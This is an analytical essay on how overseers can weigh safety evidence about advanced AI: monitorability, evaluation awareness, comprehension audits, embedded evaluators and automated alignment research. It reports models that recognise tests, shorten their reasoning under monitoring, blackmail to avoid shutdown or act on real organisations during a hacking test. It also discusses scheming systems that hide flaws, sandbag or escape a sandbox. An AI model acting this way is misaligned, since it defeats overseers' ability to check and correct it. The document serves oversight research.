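In December 2026 AISI announced that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their working, and are better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when asked. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures for how often models leave a subject out without being told to.

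In one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. Google and OpenAI acknowledge that their newest models are harder to monitor than the previous ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

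A system's ability to recognize tests matters because the overseer uses its good behavior in tests to predict that it will behave well in use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, points out that a system that can tell the two settings apart may behave more safely in tests than in use.

Suppose that a safe system passes every test. An unsafe one passes every test that it recognises, and half of those that it mistakes for real use. If it recognises none, ten passes in a row have a likelihood ratio of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, in favour of safety. If it recognises each test with a probability of 96%, independently of the others, the ratio is

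$$\frac{1}{(0.96+0.04\times0.5)^{10}}\approx 1.2$$

The overseer would need about 340 passes to reach 1,000 again, and if the system recognised every test, no number of passes would be enough. This is a bad case, chosen to show the mechanism. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it is not, or may behave the same either way, and the 96% figure does not show whether either happened.

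She needs two separate rates of misbehaviour, one for the tests that the system recognised as tests and one for those it did not. Suppose these rates were 1% and 5%. If the system recognised 96% of its tests, the developer would report an overall rate of just under 1.2%, although 5% might be the better forecast for real use. Comparing the two rates is still imperfect, because tests that are easy to recognise may also differ from the rest in other ways.

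Without such figures, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI repeated its hacking test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

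Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence. A model might excuse its behaviour by reasoning that nothing in the test is real, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that such reasoning can be invalid, and they advise evaluators to count the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway. The research institute IAPS notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that much of what researchers know about systems that deliberately underperform comes from reading the systems' written reasoning. Evidence from tests and evidence from written reasoning can therefore fail together.

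### Whether staff understand what they built

The people who directed the system are another source of evidence. If they can explain the work without help, at least someone has assessed it directly, and the overseer can rely on them as she would on any expert. But she can no longer assume that they have assessed it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

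They also studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, but only roughly, because the figures cover different sets of changes. Comments per line might also have fallen because the code was cleaner.

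Their proposal, from October 2026, is to examine the staff. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training method, and calls in the people who directed it and accepted its results. They are responsible for all of it, however much the AI did, and they get too little notice to cram. The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes and is much like a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

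| Subject | What at least one person present must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, research decisions | Deep understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity and due consideration |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The auditors check whether the staff understood the work when they approved it, and award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap in that understanding means a failure. The company must then pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the staff have closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The staff can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The audit should not harm anyone's performance review.

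Auditors would check only a random sample of contributions. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Nobody has yet tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading criteria immature and warn that qualified auditors are few and mostly depend on the goodwill of the companies they would have to fail. Secret projects could also escape the audits. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, which alone would not make automated research safe.

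The table also has a weakness for judging alignment research, because it applies the strictest standard to how the work was built and a looser one to what the results mean, which is where a safety argument is most likely to go wrong. A team could explain every line of an experiment and still share the system's mistaken interpretation of it, particularly if they learned that interpretation from the system. A failed audit is therefore better evidence than a pass, because it shows the overseer that the company had little basis for approving the work.

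### Inspectors inside the company

Outsiders can see very little of this evidence unless the developer gives someone access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

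| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the developer can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal report alone | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Redact sensitive information, but not veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within a scope agreed with each | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

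The terms in the first row come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Anthropic did not redact. The next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

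Because some of the evidence is redacted, an outside reader can see METR's verdict but cannot retrace how METR reached it. She has to rely on METR as Goldman's novice relies on a trusted appraiser. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the verdict would be hard to check even with access to it.

The overseer also has to consider the appraiser's interests. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which rule out a veto, but the objection about authority still stands. Anthropic's chief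 executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Social ties give evaluators a reason to be lenient, so the overseer can trust METR's criticisms of Anthropic more than its reassurances.

Reassurance is easier to judge when evaluators say exactly what they tested. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes Apollo Research's plan to divide a developer's case into separate claims, including that AI monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents and that the monitors would detect an agent that had escaped control. If the monitors covered 90% of internal uses and detected 80% of the escapes there, 28% of all escapes would go unnoticed, assuming escapes are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored uses. Readers can calculate this only if the developer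 lets the assessors publish both figures.

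## Deciding what to accept from automated alignment research

Alignment research done largely by AI systems may be the hardest work an overseer has to judge. Companies want such research because making advanced AI safe may take an enormous amount of work, and human researchers are few and slow. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, an AI system and human researchers study how to align the system's successor. They then combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the successor is to be dangerously misaligned. If the assessment is reassuring enough, the company puts the successor to work, partly on assessing the system that comes after it.

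These assessments have to be very good because the risk adds up over generations. Even if each assessment correctly put the chance of a dangerous successor at 1%, the chance of at least one dangerous system in ten generations would be almost 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if the AI system does not sabotage the research, because people may accept a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside the possibility that nobody finds a solution.

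### Why an AI system's mistakes may be harder to find

Nobody can give the successor a real chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of small models trained to deceive. Someone then has to judge what to conclude about the successor from those results, how to combine results that may share mistakes, and which lines of research deserve more resources. These tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, and an AI system that learns them from human verdicts will also learn the human errors.

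At present, people make most of these judgements, while AI systems optimise for measures that people have chosen. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to take over the choice of measures and eventually much of the safety assessment, leaving people to read reports as a funding body does from its grant holders. A flawed measure can do more damage than a flawed experiment, because every later study that optimises for it inherits the flaw.

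Human researchers also make mistakes on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI system's mistakes may be harder to find:

1. Training on human approval leaves in the mistakes that reviewers miss.
2. AI systems make mistakes that a person would not, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
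3. Systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
4. AI systems produce so much research that an assessment may rest on a huge number of papers, with more hidden connections between them and less time to review each one.
5. Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Experiments have shown that training on approval can teach a model to mislead its judges. There is also some evidence that AI agents doing research think alike. When Chen and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to reduce sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one earlier paper. The agents shared a literature survey and could read one another's results, which probably caused some of the similarity. The file name is a less worrying example, since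 a reviewer who has seen the mistake once can search for it. The fifth reason is a conjecture about systems that do not exist yet.

### Tests that nobody can safely run

In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, gives the example of commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold over 50 years. As airlines kept flying, investigators could study each crash. A company that deploys a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

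Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that capabilities research does not have this problem to the same degree. Whether a research idea is good may be a fuzzy question, but benchmark scores eventually show the answer. If the idea was bad, the company has wasted some money. Griffin worries that AI could therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, leaving alignment behind even if it is solvable in principle.

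Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance. He thinks experiments can still be useful, because people often predict behaviour they have not observed. For example, before he hands Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it.

That is a fair reply, but the confidence comes from experience with Bob and many other people who have held knives. For a new AI system, the nearest equivalent is experience with earlier systems that had fewer opportunities to do harm. Griffin thinks much of the disagreement is about how well lessons from present models apply to superhuman ones, and whether AI abilities will grow smoothly or in jumps.

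Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports opposing views on this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, says developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, since progress has been smooth and no single model will gain a decisive advantage. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Smooth progress makes Carlsmith's kind of prediction safer, provided researchers have time to learn from each model before the next arrives and the models have not become better at hiding failures.

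### Why safety evidence is hard to add up

If testing cannot settle the question, the overseer has to combine many weaker pieces of evidence. Debate and similar methods of scalable oversight are poorly suited to this. Debate works by tracing a false conclusion back to a false claim or faulty step that the judge can recognise. But the conclusion of a safety assessment can be wrong even when every paper it draws on is right, including about its own uncertainty.

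A judge could examine each of the ten papers in the earlier example and find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is treating papers that share one theory as independent evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues add that splitting a fuzzy question can leave smaller questions that are still fuzzy. For example, the overseer might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately deceptive model reveals about whether the successor is scheming, and human experts might disagree. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

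One way around the problem is to have an AI system pick out a few key papers, but then the overseer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach: having an AI system produce a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. They would score these studies by how well another system could use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. People could check the smaller set more carefully. However, if all the original papers shared a mistake, the new studies could score well by repeating it.

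Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems have proposed drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on others. An overseer who did this for alignment research would avoid counting a known assumption many times, but she would not discover an assumption that nobody had noticed.

### The case for trusting empirical work

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he sets a lower target. He wants an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be much easier to build and evaluate than an aligned superintelligence. Such systems could then do the remaining research faster than people. He divides the work by how people can evaluate it.

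| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether an agreed measure has improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Judging a safety strategy before anyone can test it |

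People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and Carlsmith expects them to do about as well with empirical alignment research. This research should in some ways be easier to evaluate than biology, because researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. A brilliant new concept can also count as normal science. Einstein's theory of relativity does, because others could check its mathematics and predictions.

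The record on conceptual research is much weaker. Carlsmith cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that the effective altruism movement spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment, even though both were human and, in Yudkowsky's view, honest. The people choosing between the two experts faced the same problem as Goldman's novice, except that many knew the subject.

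The most important part of Carlsmith's argument is that empirical research can improve the evaluation of conceptual research. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods. For example, they could plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them. They could create a simulated society and test whether a method helps people predict what will happen in it. They could also study how behaviour on easy tasks carries over to harder tasks that people can still grade, which would provide evidence about behaviour on tasks that people cannot grade.

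Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can reach his target without major conceptual advances, just as they can build an AI that does physics without first making much progress in physics. He adds that people would still have to combine the evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk, which is partly conceptual work.

His proposal would probably improve oversight, but a method that finds planted flaws may still miss mistakes that no person would have thought to plant. Empirical research also depends on someone deciding what to measure. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classifies benchmark design as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of current empirical research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) would give measurable tasks even to AI systems that people do not trust, but would have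 people choose the measures and judge whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Chen and colleagues had their agents work only on behaviours that already had benchmarks, and included this limit in the title of one version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents' success supports Carlsmith's optimism about measurable problems but gives little guidance on how to find the right measure for a new problem.

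### Leike's plan and a reply

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks people need only build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and trustworthy enough to take over. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that such a system is in sight. During 2025, Claude took over much of his team's research, including writing almost all the code and reading most transcripts of models' behaviour. It also passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Leike is optimistic about keeping such systems aligned because simple remedies have worked well on current models. In 2025, Anthropic added training examples aimed at agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The measured rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote in January 2026.

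That was progress in the situations Anthropic tested. But six months later, during a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real organisations. The near-zero rate in known situations had not ruled out serious misbehaviour in a new one.

Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this has to stop automation, because AI systems that lack the judgement to pick promising ideas can try a great many, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

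Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied below the post with three objections. He argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a field that relies on one model, or a few similar ones, may have nobody to notice a shared mistake. He also argued that the work involves fuzzy judgements throughout. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, and nobody can check every choice. Finally, he expects these judgements to get worse as models move beyond human work. People have left many examples of how to explain a proof clearly, but there will be none for superhuman research, so training will have to rely more on people's preferences.

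Pfau's point about shared mistakes is a strong objection to Leike's use of repetition. Repeating an experiment guards against luck, but if the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.77, any number of repetitions would count as at most 1.3 independent ones. Pfau's point about pervasive judgement is less decisive, because many small choices hardly affect the result. As long as people still evaluate the important findings, they can notice a recurring mistake and change the agents' instructions. This depends on people understanding the findings they approve, which comprehension audits are meant to check.

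### Where they disagree

All these writers regard fuzzy or conceptual judgement as the hard part. Carlsmith and Leike believe people can build a trustworthy AI researcher before having to rely on AI for much of that judgement. Bowkis, Pfau and their colleagues think that ordinary experiments already involve such judgement and that the final safety assessment depends on it.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of argument could justify trusting a more capable system. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports Carlsmith's view that independent lines of evidence could make a safety case reasonably easy to verify. Others suspect that this works only if aligning a superintelligence does not require a superhuman argument. If it does, an overseer might have all the necessary evidence and still be unable to tell whether it supports the conclusion.

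Africa also describes an earlier, practical obstacle, which is that researchers have yet to turn many of their concerns into precise questions. For example, to be confident that a test detects deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, they need a sufficiently precise definition of it. He expects AI to help by suggesting definitions, but in March 2026 he doubted that it would be able to choose the right one within 18 months.

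Carlsmith's optimism is justified for individual experiments, since other people can repeat them and inspect the methods. Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger case on the overall assessment, because nobody has shown that an oversight method can combine pieces of evidence that share unknown errors. Independent evidence would help a great deal, but an overseer should not assume that she has it when the same few models designed, ran and reviewed most of the studies. She can get closer to independence by asking for work from a different company's model, or from people who have not seen the first result.

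### A procedure for the overseer

An overseer cannot avoid the problem by rejecting every result. Barak expects no clear gap between when AI systems can do expert research and when powerful AI agents are widely used, so other people will keep deploying systems while the overseer waits. He also expects safety to come from many overlapping protections rather than one brilliant discovery. The overseer can therefore accept a result for a limited use without relying on it for everything.

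A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. **Split the claim.** Separate what the AI system measured from what it inferred, and find the part on which the decision depends.
2. **Test what can be tested safely.** Use questions and data that neither the AI system nor its developer has used.
3. **Examine each remaining indicator.** Ask whether something other than the claimed contribution could explain it (nexus), whether it adds anything to the other indicators (independence), and whether the system could have influenced it.
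4. **Discount whatever training rewarded.** An indicator loses most of its value if the developer trained the system to score well on it. It also loses value if the developer kept trying new versions until one scored well.
5. **Set the required confidence.** Base it on how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it.
6. **Write down what would change the decision.** Do this before the results arrive, because a persuasive report can make a weak result seem good enough.

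Carlsmith's distinction between training on a detector and using it to check the result explains the fourth step. Suppose a tool detects lies from a model's internal states. If the developer trains the model until the tool stops detecting lies, the model may have learned to lie in a way the tool misses. If the developer uses the tool only once, after training, and it finds no lies, that is better evidence that the model is honest. Repeated checks give evidence of intermediate strength, which weakens as the developer tries more versions.

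The procedure needs stricter standards if the system that did the research might be scheming. Such a system could plant mistakes meant to stay hidden for years, whereas one that is only trying to get its work approved has no reason to plan beyond the review. Carlsmith thinks people could still get useful empirical work from a scheming system, because they can check experiments more directly than conceptual arguments. But the system could also hold back its best ideas, and reviewers could not detect this by examining the work it submitted.

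### A method that makes the successor honest

Suppose an AI system reports a new training method that it says makes its successor honest. The overseer splits the report into three claims: the successor scores well on honesty tests, the method caused those scores, and the successor will be honest when a lie would benefit it and nobody could check.

She can test the claim about scores by running new questions, and the claim about the cause by training another copy of the successor without the method. But her decision depends on the claim about lies that nobody could check, for which she has only indirect evidence. One in five comparable methods has worked in the past, so she starts with a 20% chance that the successor is honest in this sense, or odds of 1 to 4.

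She has three indicators: the successor passed the honesty tests, a panel of reviewers approved the report, and a second AI study reached the same conclusion. She first treats them as independent and free from manipulation, then corrects for any dependence or manipulation.

| Indicator | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest, at face value | Likelihood ratio | Chance if dishonest, corrected | Likelihood ratio |
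|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor passes the tests | 90% | 6% | 15 | 48% | 1.9 |
| Reviewers approve | 80% | 10% | 8 | 60% | 1.3 |
| Second study agrees | 75% | 15% | 5 | 60% | 1.25 |
| All three | | | 600 | | 3.1 |

The tests have a nexus problem, because a dishonest successor could pass them by recognising that they are tests. The overseer estimates a 50% chance that it would, in which case it would pass as often as an honest one. The chance that a dishonest successor passes is then

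$$0.5\times0.90+0.5\times0.06=0.48$$

The AI system may be able to influence the reviewers' approval, because the developer trained it on their verdicts. When the overseer gave the reviewers some reports that she knew were wrong, they approved 60% of them. A copy of the same system carried out the second study, so that study is not independent. When the overseer gave several copies problems on which the system had already reached a false conclusion, 60% of the copies repeated that conclusion.

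At face value, the three indicators multiply the odds that the successor is honest by 600, from 1:4 to 150:1, which is a 99.3% chance. After the corrections, they multiply the odds by only 3.1, and the chance is 44%.

To decide what to do, she compares the gain $G$ if the successor is honest with the loss $L$ if it is not. Going ahead is worthwhile, on average, if the probability $p$ that it is honest satisfies

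$$p\,G>(1-p)\,L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

One option is a reversible trial. The successor would spend a month on a sealed computer, doing tasks whose answers the staff already know, and nobody would use its output. If it were dishonest, the company would lose time and computing power worth half of what it stood to gain, so the required probability that it is honest is one third. The other option is to deploy the successor widely. The loss from dishonesty would then be 99 times the gain, so the required probability is 99%.

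| | Chance the successor is honest | Trial (needs 33%) | Deployment (needs 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| Indicators at face value | 99.3% | Accept | Accept |
| Indicators corrected | 44% | Accept | Reject |

The corrected evidence is good enough for the trial, which she would have rejected without it, but nowhere near good enough for deployment. A loss of 99 times the gain is also far too low for a possible catastrophe. If the loss were a million times the gain, the required probability would be 99.9999%, and even the face-value figures would fall far short. She would do better to reduce the possible loss, for example by limiting what the successor can do without a person's permission.

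Her estimates are rough, so she should check which ones could change her decision. If the chance of a dishonest successor recognising the tests were 90% instead of 50%, the chance that the successor is honest would fall to 31%, and she should reject the trial as well as deployment. If a dishonest successor could never recognise the tests, the chance of honesty would rise to 86%, still too low for deployment. Measuring test recognition is therefore worthwhile before she decides on the trial, but no result would justify deployment.

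She must also make sure that the trial is reversible. The successor must have no internet access, unlike Mythos 5 in its hacking test. Otherwise, it could copy itself elsewhere during a month of seemingly harmless work.

Before the trial starts, she writes down what each outcome would mean. She expects an honest successor to finish the month without an apparent lie 95% of the time, and a dishonest one to do so 30% of the time. A clean month would raise the chance that the successor is honest from 44% to 71%. An apparent lie would cut that chance to 5%, so she commits to stopping the trial if she sees one. Even after a clean month, she would need further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 40 before deployment, so the sensible next step would be a slightly larger trial on different tasks.

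She should also decide in advance what happens if the company retrains the successor after a failure and asks for another trial. If the successor stayed dishonest through ten independent trials, the company would still have a 97% chance of getting at least one clean month, so she should insist on seeing the result of every trial.
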